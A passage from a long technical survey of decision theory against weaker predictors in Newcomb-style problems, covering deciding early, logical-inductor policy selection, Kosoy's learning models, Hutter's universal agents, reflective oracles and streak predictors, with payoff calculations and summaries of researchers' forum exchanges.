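An agent that tries to learn the prediction first will always miss this deadline. Suppose N is 1,000 and the agent could run for a billion steps. The agent begins by simulating the predictor, which runs the agent for 1,000 steps. This simulation takes the agent more than 1,000 steps, so the real predictor stops before the agent decides and leaves the box empty. The agent learns that the box is empty, two-boxes and gets 1. Another agent with the same computing power might find after 600 steps that it will get 10 if it one-boxes immediately. If it does, it gets the 10 and leaves almost all of its computing power unused.

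Nesov's answer to Dai about the proof-based problem relied on the same kind of early decision. An agent that decides early uses general reasoning about how the prediction depends on its action. A weak predictor may be able to reproduce that reasoning, though it cannot reproduce a long simulation.

Nesov's rule against learning the prediction too early needs to cover only a short search. Misleading proofs are again the main danger, and the agent can rule them out as before. If the genuine proof about one-boxing and a misleading one are each at most L symbols long, they combine into a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not one-box. The agent therefore needs to guard against such proofs only up to about that length. If L is 1,000 symbols, that is a little over 2,000 symbols, however much computing power the agent has. One commenter objected that the length of the guarded search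 is part of the agent's program, so increasing it could also increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said the method needs some upper limit on L.

Nesov also suggested that an agent controls an event when it cannot predict the event outright but can predict what the event will be given each action it might take. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has computed the contents of the box has lost control of them in this sense. Slepnev liked the idea of deciding early but did not know how to formalize it in general.

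Kosoy worries instead that an agent with much more computing power than the predictor can always make it fail by computing the prediction and doing the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. In the limited predictor problem, the attempt would cost the agent money. It would run past the limit, find that the predictor had assumed two-boxing, and one-box to contradict the prediction, for a payoff of 0.

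### Learning to avoid expensive computation

None of this explains how an agent would learn that it should decide early. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Demski suggests that it could practice. Before a game in which the players see each other's source code, the agent spends part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly chosen games of the same kind and tries to maximize its score in each. It may notice that, in games that reward predictability, it does better when it decides early. It may also notice this too late, in which case two-boxing is probably the best it can do. Demski has the same idea in mind for logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute longer.

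Kosoy answered with a model in which the agent learns the lesson from repeated play. The model uses what Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run programs on a computer. Kosoy described the game as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect. In terms of Newcomb's problem, the agent cooperates by one-boxing and the predictor cooperates by filling the box.

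At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, which includes everything the agent has stored from earlier rounds. It knows the rest of the agent's source code and tries to simulate the coming round. It succeeds as long as the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run too. If the agent runs a program that needs more, the prediction may be wrong, and Kosoy suggests that the predictor could then assume defection. This gives the same payoffs as Slepnev's table, with "runs only programs the predictor can run" in place of "decides within N steps".

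The agent can learn the hypothesis that if it runs no computationally demanding programs and cooperates by one-boxing, the predictor will cooperate. Kosoy calls this hypothesis incomplete because it describes only some situations. For example, it doesn't describe what the predictor does when the agent runs a demanding program. The agent judges an incomplete hypothesis by the reward it guarantees regardless of what happens in the situations it leaves open. This one guarantees 10 per round to an agent that avoids demanding programs and one-boxes. If no policy can earn more than 10 per round, the agent will converge to that behavior.

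Kosoy also considers a variant in which the agent learns to predict the predictor, by observing its own state and learning the exact rule that leads from this state to the prediction. In Drescher's problem, this kind of knowledge led the agent to take both boxes, but here it does not affect the agent's choice. From the rule, the agent knows what the box will contain in each state, but not which state it will be in, so the hypothesis guarantees only the 1 from two-boxing with an empty box. An agent that can secure 10 by relying on the other hypothesis does not need this guarantee.

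The learning agent also avoids the difficulty with random values of N, because it doesn't need to find a proof that mentions N. If the predictor can run about 10^30 steps, the agent only needs to learn that it does well when it runs no computation longer than, say, a million steps. That hypothesis is true and short, even if the predictor's exact limit is hard to describe.

For this to work, the agent's prior has to give some weight to the possibility that running a program has side effects. Most models of computation treat a program as something that only returns an answer. An agent whose prior ruled out side effects would see that one-boxing sometimes pays 10 and sometimes 0, but could not attribute the difference to the programs it had run. If it ran a long-running program in half of the rounds and always one-boxed, it would average 5 and have no reason to stop running it. Kosoy thinks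 a prior that allows for side effects is more realistic anyway. But it gives the agent more possibilities to learn about, and Kosoy suggests that a prior biased towards few side effects might be better. The agent also has to care enough about later rounds for learning to be worthwhile.

The model also assumes that the predictor sees any random bits the agent uses and is fast enough to run the agent's ordinary deliberation, including whatever the agent does to update its hypotheses. For simplicity, Kosoy assumes that no program continues from one round into the next. The predictor sees the results of past computation as part of the state, so only computation within the current round can make it fail.

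Finally, the predictor must not be exploitable, which depends on what it predicts when its simulation runs out of steps. If it predicted one-boxing instead of two-boxing, the agent could run a program that takes too many steps to simulate in every round, take both boxes and get 11. A learning agent that discovered this would have an incentive to think for as long as possible.

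## Choosing a policy before the prediction is known

An agent that searches for proofs learns nothing about the predictor unless it proves a theorem about it. Most reasoners have some opinion about a calculation before they finish it, and logical inductors model such opinions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes one such algorithm, which assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including claims about the outputs of long-running programs and about its own probabilities.

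The algorithm works like a market. A statement's probability is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the traders are programs that buy and sell these shares. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. If an agent one-boxed in every one of an endless series of games while the algorithm kept putting the probability of one-boxing at 0.3, a trader could buy one share per game and gain 0.7 each time. A logical inductor's probability for one-boxing therefore has to approach 1.

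Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) restates the agent-simulates-predictor problem using inductors. In the nth game of a series, the agent has time to run an inductor for n steps. The predictor runs the same inductor for only g(n) steps, with g(n) < n, and fills the opaque box according to the probability it then assigns to one-boxing. If g(n) is small enough, the agent can compute the prediction before it acts. The players differ only in running time. Proof strength, which separated them in the proof-based versions, no longer matters because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

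### Acting on the latest beliefs

The obvious way to use an inductor is to run it for all n steps and then take the action with the higher expected payoff. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that this can fail even when nobody predicts the agent. In Garrabrant's example the agent may take 5 or 10, and its payoff is whatever it takes. (Garrabrant also divides the payoffs by a constant, which does not affect the choice.)

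Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes 5 and nothing if it takes 10. These bets set the market's expectations, so the agent takes 5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void because the agent did not take 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next game. One commenter proposed keeping the inductor's probability for each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat, who has also worked on logical induction, replied that the trader would still lose nothing, because it can lose the bet about taking 10 only if the agent actually takes 10.

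The usual remedy is for the agent to explore, trying every action now and then. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes 5 whenever the inductor gives that action a probability below some small number ε, and does the same for 10. This makes any confident forecast of the agent's behaviour false, so the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore. The trader now loses money on its bets about taking 10, and the agent learns to take 10 in all but a fraction ε of games. Exploring can be dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous. *Density Zero Exploration* looks at how rare exploration can become, and notes that the total amount of exploration still has to be infinite. An agent that explored with probability 1/2ⁿ in game n would explore only about once in total, and a trader with enough money could survive the loss.

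Making exploration rarer does not help with a more serious problem, which appears once the payoff depends on a prediction. In Garrabrant's second game, the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking 5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has the same beliefs as the agent. Taking 5 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking 10 to two-boxing. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are as follows:

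| | Agent takes 5 | Agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes 5 (predicted probability 0.99) | 104 | 109 |
| Agent usually takes 10 (predicted probability 0.01) | 6 | 11 |

The agent would do best to settle on 5 and collect about 104 per game. But whichever action it habitually takes at first, it finds by exploring that taking 10 earns 5 more. The inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same in those games as in the others. The agent therefore compares the two actions under one fixed prediction, as the dominance argument does, and never observes what would happen if it took 5 predictably. It ends up taking 10 almost always and collects about 11 per game.

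The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor assigns probability p to one-boxing and puts 10p in the opaque box. The agent will learn by experimenting that one-boxing pays 10p and two-boxing pays 10p + 1. It will two-box more often, p will fall, and the agent will end up with little more than 1 per game.

A stronger predictor would make this easier to learn. If it could foresee when the agent explores, taking 5 in those games would yield 105 and taking 10 would yield 10, so the agent would soon learn that 5 is better.

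### Information that the predictor lacks

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even when the predictor is very powerful. The agent now knows a random bit b that the predictor does not know. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If b is 1, the agent also receives 100 times the predictor's probability that it would take 5 if b were 0.

The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1, which averages 57.5 against a predictor that knows the policy. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes 10 in both cases. When b is 0, there is no bonus to earn, and when b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. The predictor foresees this, so the agent averages 10.

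A Bayesian agent could solve this problem by choosing its policy according to its prior beliefs about b, as updateless decision theory recommends. But when Garrabrant wrote, nobody knew how to combine this approach with uncertainty about mathematics. A logical inductor's beliefs do not come from updating a prior in the usual way, so the agent has no prior to go back to.

### Policy selection

Demski's solution uses the inductor's own earlier beliefs in place of a prior. The idea appears in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, which starts from the fact that ordinary exploration only shows what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. But if exploration is made predictable to the inductor as well as to the other player, the inductor's estimates for the actions it can rule out may be worthless again. The exploration should therefore be unpredictable to the beliefs that guide the agent's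 choice but predictable to the other player. This is possible if the agent chooses using the inductor's beliefs from an early stage and the other player has time to run the inductor for longer.

An agent that used only early beliefs would be predictable but not very intelligent. Demski therefore has the agent use them to choose a policy, which then decides what to do with the later beliefs. In game n, the agent does the following:

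1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be log n.
2. Go through a list of policies, each of them a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after n steps and outputs an action. Use the early beliefs to estimate the expected payoff of adopting each policy.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
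4. Run the inductor for the full n steps, give the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy and take the action it outputs.

In symbols, the policy chosen when the agent is not exploring is the π that maximizes

E_f(n)(payoff | the agent adopts π),

where E_f(n) is the expectation according to the inductor's beliefs after f(n) steps. After so few steps, the inductor may not yet have assigned probabilities to statements about game n in particular. Demski's full formula therefore asks how well a policy does in an unspecified game x for which f(x) = f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, for instance, the agent makes the same estimates for every game from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151. The policy can still take the actual game into account later.

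The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must not grow too fast. If many new policies were on the list, the one with the highest estimate would often be one that the inductor had overrated. Demski expects slow enough growth to prevent this, because a trader could then identify the policies with the top estimates and profit by betting against them.

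In principle, the agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, because "take the action with the highest expected payoff according to the latest beliefs" is one of the policies available here. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it were responding to everything it has observed, while an agent that simply responds to its observations cannot always behave as if it had selected a policy.

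### Why the agent one-boxes

Suppose f(n) is much smaller than g(n), and the predictor fills the box if it considers one-boxing likely enough.

1. After f(n) steps, the agent has not yet computed the prediction. It compares a policy of always one-boxing with a policy of acting on the latest beliefs, which would two-box.
2. The predictor has enough time to run the inductor for f(n) steps and repeat the agent's choice of policy, including any random choice the agent makes in order to explore. In earlier games in which the agent happened to try the one-boxing policy, the box was therefore full, and in those in which it tried the other policy, the box was empty. The early beliefs reflect this, so they put the value of the first policy near 10 and that of the second near 1.
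3. The agent chooses to one-box. The predictor repeats the calculation, gives one-boxing a high probability and fills the box.
4. The agent runs the inductor for the remaining steps and learns that the box is full. Its policy tells it to one-box anyway, and it gets 10.

In step 4 the agent, like Drescher's, knows that it could get 11 by taking both boxes, but it has already settled how to respond to this knowledge. Exploration in step 2 provides the information that was missing from Garrabrant's game, because the predictor can now see which policy the agent is trying. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the predictor could not repeat the choice, and exploration would be as uninformative as it was there.

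An updateless agent does not have to avoid learning the prediction. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that such an agent reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Martín Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is that the agent has to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, and agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently.

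The same trick does not seem to work for agents that rely on proofs. According to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, such an agent would have to choose after a search short enough for the predictor to follow but long enough to verify that the predictor makes no false predictions. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any search length meets both conditions. An inductor has an easier task because it can learn to trust a predictor whose reasoning it cannot verify.

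### Thresholds and proportional boxes

The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probability to decide how much to put in the box. One of Demski's predictors fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent can choose a policy of one-boxing slightly more than 95% of the time. If it one-boxes with probability 0.96, the box always holds 10, and the agent gains an extra 1 by two-boxing in the other 4% of games, for an average of 10.04. At 0.94, the box would always be empty and the average would fall to 0.06.

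The agent gains from randomizing only if its random draw is hidden from the predictor, which could otherwise leave the box empty whenever the agent was about to two-box. Even with a hidden draw, the gain over always one-boxing is at most 0.05 per game, and the agent risks losing the whole prize if the predictor's estimate is slightly too low.

Demski's other predictor fills the box in proportion to its belief. If the agent one-boxes with probability q and the predictor estimates q correctly, the opaque box holds 10q. The agent also takes the transparent box with probability 1 − q, so it receives on average

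10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q.

The expected payoff is highest when q = 1, so the agent chooses a policy of always one-boxing. If it two-boxed in one more game out of a hundred, it would gain an average of 0.01 per game from the transparent box and lose 0.10 from the opaque one. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs considers only the gain, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed when it chooses.

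In both cases the predictor may be wrong in early games. Demski claims that if the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor will eventually get every game right, even though it runs for far fewer steps than the agent.

### How early to choose

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because its success depends on a good choice of f, and the theory has no rule for choosing f. The agent has to select its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the prediction.

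The early beliefs may be very poor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write that these beliefs "can be almost anything", since the inductor has not had time to make them coherent. Suppose that, under the early beliefs, the predictor has only a 5% chance of correctly foreseeing a one-boxing policy, and the box is empty otherwise. The expected value of one-boxing is then 0.5 and that of two-boxing is at least 1, so the agent selects a policy of two-boxing. Exploration will eventually correct this, but the correction has to reach the beliefs the inductor holds after f(n) steps, and f(n) may grow extremely slowly. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent will not have 1,000 steps of thought for choosing its policy until n reaches 2^1000, or about 10^301.

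A faster-growing f would improve the early beliefs, but fewer predictors could reproduce the agent's choice of policy. If n is 10^12, the logarithm gives the agent about 40 steps to choose a policy. A predictor that runs for a million steps can easily reproduce this choice, but one that runs for 20 steps cannot. To do well against the weaker predictor, the agent would have to choose after fewer than 20 steps, with even worse beliefs.

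The same conflict appears in counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. In one version, the "coin" is a mathematical fact that the agent can eventually compute. Policy selection learns to pay if the fact is too hard to work out in f(n) steps. For the agent to learn to pay when the fact is easier, f has to grow more slowly, and Demski notes that the agent must then also accept "crazier possibilities".

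There may sometimes be no suitable f. Demski imagines someone who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it selects its policy early enough, it will plant them. But if it can infer that it exists from a description of itself in its axioms, it may already know when it selects its policy that it has passed the check, and so see no reason to plant anything.

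Demski also gives a problem that policy selection probably fails whatever f is. A troll blows up a bridge if and only if an agent crosses it to explore. The agent gets 5 for staying put, 10 for crossing safely and 0 for crossing while exploring. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only to explore, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield 0. Löb's theorem implies that if a system of axioms can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. So the agent can prove that crossing yields 0, and it stops crossing. A slower f only delays the discovery of this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it.

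### Choosing how to choose

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter on Demski's post, asked whether the agent could look for problems of this kind at the very beginning and decide then what to do. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are not good enough to recognize such problems. Armstrong also suggested committing to ignore the critical information. That works in special cases, but Demski doubted that all information divides neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore. A policy can specify any response to a piece of information.

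Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later proposed adding a level. The agent would first run the inductor for f(f(n)) steps and use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs it will have after f(n) steps. The f(n)-step beliefs would then determine how it uses its beliefs after n steps. Demski replied that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much might give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that responds to too much might miss opportunities to cooperate.

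Soto answered that additional levels can help in particular cases, and that he and Demski had used some in their own work. But the trade-off remains, because each new level gives the agent more protection against learning something too soon while making it rely on less developed beliefs for its first decision. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is 2^1024, an agent with one level chooses its policy after 1,024 steps, while an agent with Ngo's extra level makes its first choice after 10 steps.

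Soto thinks that no general rule can resolve this. To know which information to leave out of its decision, an agent must either have thought for a long time, and so have already learned a great deal, or have started with the right beliefs by luck. How fast f should grow then depends on the problems the agent is likely to meet. Experience might help with that. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), for example, studies agents that face decisions repeatedly and follow the hypotheses that predict high rewards and turn out to be right.

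One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* would rather give up part of the goal. This commenter's agent would keep to its earlier policy when it observed something new about the world, but would always act on the results of its own calculations. It would never have a reason to think less, and it could commit itself by other means when necessary. However, if it computed the prediction in Newcomb's problem, it would take both boxes unless it had already made such a commitment. Soto objected that the agent would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about them, which is the original difficulty again.

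In *Understanding Trust*, the best policy depends on what the predictor takes into account. In a variation on counterfactual mugging, the coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its calculations like the practice tosses, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to.

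They do not yet know how to build such an agent from a logical inductor. A policy would have to specify what to do for every possible set of later beliefs, but a statement listing all of an inductor's probabilities is much longer than any statement the inductor currently gives a probability to. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle statements of this size. Soto and Demski earlier tried to add the missing conditions and produced a version of updateless decision theory, though *Understanding Trust* describes it as "not a very good one".

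## Weak predictors inside the agent's hypothesis class

Policy selection can lead an agent to one-box, but only if someone has chosen a suitable function f. A Bayesian agent that plays repeatedly can take the simpler approach of learning how the predictor behaves. Its hypothesis class then has to contain the predictor. A predictor that runs the whole agent usually takes too much computation to fit, but a much weaker one can fit. The agent learns to one-box against some weak predictors, but with others it ends up with a perfect model of the predictor and a reward of 1 per round.

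### How weak is weak enough?

Suppose the hypothesis class consists of all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per round. There are 2^(l+1) − 1 binary strings of up to l bits, so an agent that runs them all and averages their forecasts needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per round. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, the agent runs about 2.1 million programs and takes up to about 2.1 billion steps per round.

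The agent's hypothesis class has a limit of 1,000 steps, so a predictor that needs 500 fits if its program is short enough. A predictor that runs the agent doesn't fit, because it needs at least 2.1 billion steps. If the limit were raised to 2.1 billion, this predictor would need about 4.4 × 10^15 steps and still wouldn't fit.

A predictor can also be much weaker than the agent and still fall outside its hypothesis class. One that takes a million steps per round has about 1/2,000 of this agent's computing power, but it exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. A predictor is only sure to be in the class if it is weaker than the agent by a factor of about 2^l. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is still very short, that factor is around 10^301.

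The factor 2^l appears in Marcus Hutter's work on universal agents, which can learn to act in any environment from a very large class. His *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) defines a mixture over all hypotheses within a given length and time limit. An agent that uses this mixture takes about 2^l times as long as an agent built for a single known environment, as his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) explains. Both agents also have to plan. A round of Newcomb's problem has two actions and two possible contents of the opaque box, so an agent that plans ten rounds ahead by brute force looks at 4^10 continuations, or about a million.

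Hutter considered such agents useless in practice because brute-force planning works badly even in chess. He designed a different agent, which does not average over time-limited environments. It runs programs of up to l bits for up to t steps each, and every program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, considering only programs that it has proved never overestimate. After a long initial search for proofs, this agent also needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per round, so it is far too slow to be one of the programs it runs.

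### Predictors as strong as the agent

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why the gap between the agent and its hypotheses remains even without limits on length and time. Solomonoff induction is the classic theory of prediction with a mixture of hypotheses that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so the theory uses a larger class that a program can list. The best predictor for that class is not computable, because a program can approach its forecasts but can never tell how close it has come. An ordinary oracle, which always gives definite answers, can make these forecasts computable. But it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the enlarged class is not computable even with the oracle.

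Reflective oracles avoid this because they may answer at random. Suppose an agent asks an oracle whether the agent will one-box with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the oracle has to give each answer with equal probability, and the agent one-boxes with probability exactly one half.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) improves on Leike's construction with these oracles. Its class contains every computable strategy and the Bayesian agents that reason about that class, so equally strong players can each have a correct hypothesis about the others. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) get a similar result with an oracle that answers queries about the agent's own mixture. They limit the number of queries each program can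 make per output, so their agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

Kusum adds that the best predictor for a reflective class can learn a partial rule. For example, it can learn that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before, even if no program generates the odd-numbered bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this. An agent with such a predictor could learn a rule for the contents of the opaque box without a correct hypothesis about everything else it observes.

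### Past choices and source code

A predictor that takes 500 steps fits in the agent's class without this machinery. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Demski asked what Kosoy's learning agent would do if it repeatedly faced a predictor that is a good learner but much slower than the agent. Demski feared that the agent would settle on two-boxing, or never settle, because whichever choice it was making, it might come to favor a hypothesis on which the other choice pays more.

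Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on what the predictor bases its predictions on. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will eventually one-box. If it only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will eventually two-box.

An environment's rule ν(e | h, a) takes as input the history h, which includes all past choices. An ordinary hypothesis can therefore describe a history-based predictor completely, including how it would respond if the agent behaved differently. For example, if the hypothesis is "the box is full whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round", an agent that plans ahead can work out that one-boxing now will bring it 10 in the next round.

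A code-reading predictor responds to the agent's program, which is not an input of ν. The program stays the same from round to round, so if the predictor ignores past choices, its output for a given agent is constant. The matching hypothesis is either "the box is always full" or "the box is always empty". Both are very simple, and the class almost certainly contains the one that matches.

Whether the box is always full or always empty, the agent learns this and takes both boxes, getting 11 if the box is full and 1 if it is empty. A predictor that knows how such an agent learns can work out the result from a few general facts about the program, as Drescher's predictor does, and it leaves the box empty.

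The agent's hypothesis is then true, so realizability holds again, and the hypothesis forecasts perfectly. If the agent started with a weight of 1/4 on "always empty" and guessed the likelier outcome each time, it would make at most two wrong forecasts. Yet it receives 1 per round, while an agent whose program simply one-boxes would receive 10.

Exploration cannot fix this, because the agent's hypothesis is already correct for both actions after every history. If the agent one-boxes as an experiment against the code-reading predictor, it finds an empty box and gets 0, as its hypothesis implied. The hypothesis leaves out only what the predictor would have done with a different program, and no rule of the form ν(e | h, a) can represent that.

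What matters here is that the agent's choices have no effect on the prediction. The predictor again doesn't need to be weak, since a very powerful one that always leaves the box empty for this agent is the same constant and fits in the class just as easily. Kosoy notes that almost any reinforcement learner will learn to one-box against a predictor that gets each round right, because the box is then full in exactly the rounds where the agent one-boxes. Such an agent comes to believe that one-boxing causes the money to appear.

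### A predictor that waits for a streak

Suppose a history-based predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent has one-boxed in each of the last m rounds. This predictor needs little more than a counter, so its program is short and fast. Even if the agent knows the rule, when it starts from an empty box it has to give up the sure payoff of 1 in each of m rounds before it gets its first prize.

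Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures this. The agent values a reward n rounds from now at γ^n times the same reward today. Always one-boxing is then worth γ^m × M/(1 − γ), because the agent gets nothing for m rounds and M in every round after that. Always two-boxing is worth k/(1 − γ). One-boxing is therefore better if

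γ^m > k/M = 0.1.

| Rounds of one-boxing required (m) | Discount factor above which one-boxing is better | Rounds after which a reward counts half, at that discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30 |

No mixture of the two plans does better. If a streak is worth starting, the agent should start it at once, because two-boxing first leaves the agent in the same state. Once the box is full, breaking the streak gains k = 1 but loses the prizes of the next m rounds. The last of these prizes alone is worth γ^m × M, which is more than k whenever the inequality holds.

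However, the agent's choice depends on whether the box is full at the start. With γ = 0.9 and m = 100, an agent that starts with an empty box two-boxes forever. If it starts with a full box, it one-boxes forever, because that is worth 100 to it and two-boxing from then on is worth 20. It would also complete a streak that someone else had begun, as long as no more than 21 rounds were missing.

The agent one-boxes here because its choice affects what the predictor puts in later boxes. This requires no special decision theory, since a causal decision theorist who plans ahead would do the same. The agent can accept that the contents of the current box are fixed and that two-boxing would pay 1 more in this round.

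### When the agent does not know how long the streak must be

An agent that is unsure of m has to risk a loss to find out. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to a predictor with m = 10 and probability 1/2 to one that never fills the box. It has to one-box for ten rounds to complete the streak, then once more to avoid breaking the streak while it checks the box. If the box is empty, the agent has lost 11 and goes back to two-boxing. The experiment is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.84, compared with 0.79 for an agent that is certain of m = 10. If the agent gives the m = 10 predictor a probability of only 1/10, γ has to be above about 0.94.

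If m could be any number, each empty box rules out only one more streak length. An agent that one-boxes for n rounds and then always two-boxes will never learn whether one more round of one-boxing would have been enough, because every hypothesis that requires a longer streak predicts the same empty boxes. An agent that keeps one-boxing risks receiving 0 forever.

Extremely patient agents can sometimes avoid this problem. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) study agents that care only about their long-run average reward. They call a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if it achieves the best possible long-run average in each of them. Such a policy does not always exist, even when the class contains the true environment, because early mistakes may be impossible to repair.

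Ryabko and Hutter's main condition is value-stability. Suppose one agent acts optimally in an environment from the start, and another makes k arbitrary choices before it begins to act well. The environment is value-stable if the second agent can keep up with the first from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. The full definition also allows for chance and for a small shortfall per round. They prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. Their policy alternates between acting on its current hypothesis and testing hypotheses that predict a higher average reward.

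The streak predictor meets this condition for any fixed m. However many times the agent has two-boxed, it can undo the effect with m rounds of one-boxing, losing at most 10m. A predictor that never fills the box is also value-stable, since past choices have no effect on it.

The following policy is self-optimizing for all these predictors. In its nth attempt, the agent one-boxes for n rounds and then, if it still has not seen a full box, two-boxes for n² rounds. Once it sees a full box, it knows m and one-boxes from then on, so its average approaches 10. If the box never fills, one-boxing takes up a shrinking share of the rounds, so the agent's average approaches 1. After 100 attempts, it has one-boxed for 5,050 rounds and two-boxed for 338,350, so one-boxing accounts for about 1.5% of all rounds.

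The result fails if recovering from past mistakes takes longer the more of them the agent has made. In an example from Ryabko and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 once the agent has taken the first action at least s times, for some threshold s, and its longest unbroken run of the second action exceeds the number of times it has taken the first. Until then, the second action gives 0. In one further environment, the second action always gives 0.

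An agent that has taken the safe action 1,000 times therefore needs to take the second action more than 1,000 times in a row to test whether it pays. The agent does not know s, so it has to repeat the test on an ever larger scale. If the second action never pays, the agent's average keeps falling back to 1/2 or less, when it could have been 1. No policy is self-optimizing for this whole class, but one would exist if the agent could rule out the environment in which the second action never pays.

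Some predictors leave the box empty forever after a single two-boxing, so an agent that tries two-boxing once can never get back to 10. For environments like this, Ryabko and Hutter aim only for the best average that an agent can still reach whatever its history, which is 1 here.

An agent that faces the code-reading predictor meets even the stricter standard. In its true environment the box is always empty, so the best possible average is 1, and the agent achieves it. A self-optimizing policy only has to do as well as any other policy in the same environment, and an agent with a one-boxing program would have been in a different environment.

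### Is two-boxing a mistake for an impatient agent?

Demski was not satisfied with Kosoy's answer even for history-based predictors. Suppose the agent plays so rarely that it hardly cares about the next game. In the streak example with m = 1 and γ = 0.05, always one-boxing is worth about 0.53 and always two-boxing about 1.05. Kosoy concluded that this agent should two-box, because it prefers a small reward now to a large one later.

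Demski compared such an agent to a person whose plans change as the date approaches. In every game the agent prefers to two-box, but it would rather have been predictable as a one-boxer, and it would commit to one-boxing in the next game if it could. Demski concluded that something has gone wrong and that it isn't a matter of the agent's preferences. Kosoy replied that the agent will make such a commitment if the predictor can see it. The agent then takes both boxes in the current game and still finds a full box in the next one.

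The streak predictor supports Kosoy's view. It reacts only to past choices, and a plan that is best at the start remains best in every later round, so the agent never has reason to regret it. Demski agreed that an agent with steep enough discounting should two-box if the predictor's first guess is fixed and only later guesses respond to the agent's actions.

But Demski also asked about the last Newcomb problem an agent expects to face. Suppose the agent knows there will be exactly 100 rounds. Against the streak predictor with m = 1, it should one-box 99 times and two-box in the last round, for a total of 991. A predictor that can foresee that the agent will two-box in round 100 will leave that round's box empty whatever the agent did earlier. The agent then has nothing to gain from one-boxing in round 99, which the predictor can also foresee. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round,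 so the agent two-boxes throughout and collects 100.

Kosoy considers steep discounting a poor test of a learning agent, because the agent starts out ignorant and has no time to learn if it hardly values the future. Kosoy therefore asks how agents behave as γ approaches 1. In the streak example, an agent that knows m will one-box once γ is close enough to 1, however large m is. Kosoy prefers this limit to fixing γ and asking what the agent does eventually, because an agent that cares mainly about the next thousand years gains little from behaving well in a million years.

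### Can a much weaker predictor be right in the first round?

Demski then changed the example so that discounting could not matter. The agent and the predictor have each other's source code and both think for a while before the first round, though the agent still has far more computing power. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it can learn from similar games it reasons through, and it is likely to be right before anyone has made an actual choice. A predictable one-boxer then receives 10 immediately and a two-boxer receives 1, so even an agent with γ = 0.05 would do better as a one-boxer.

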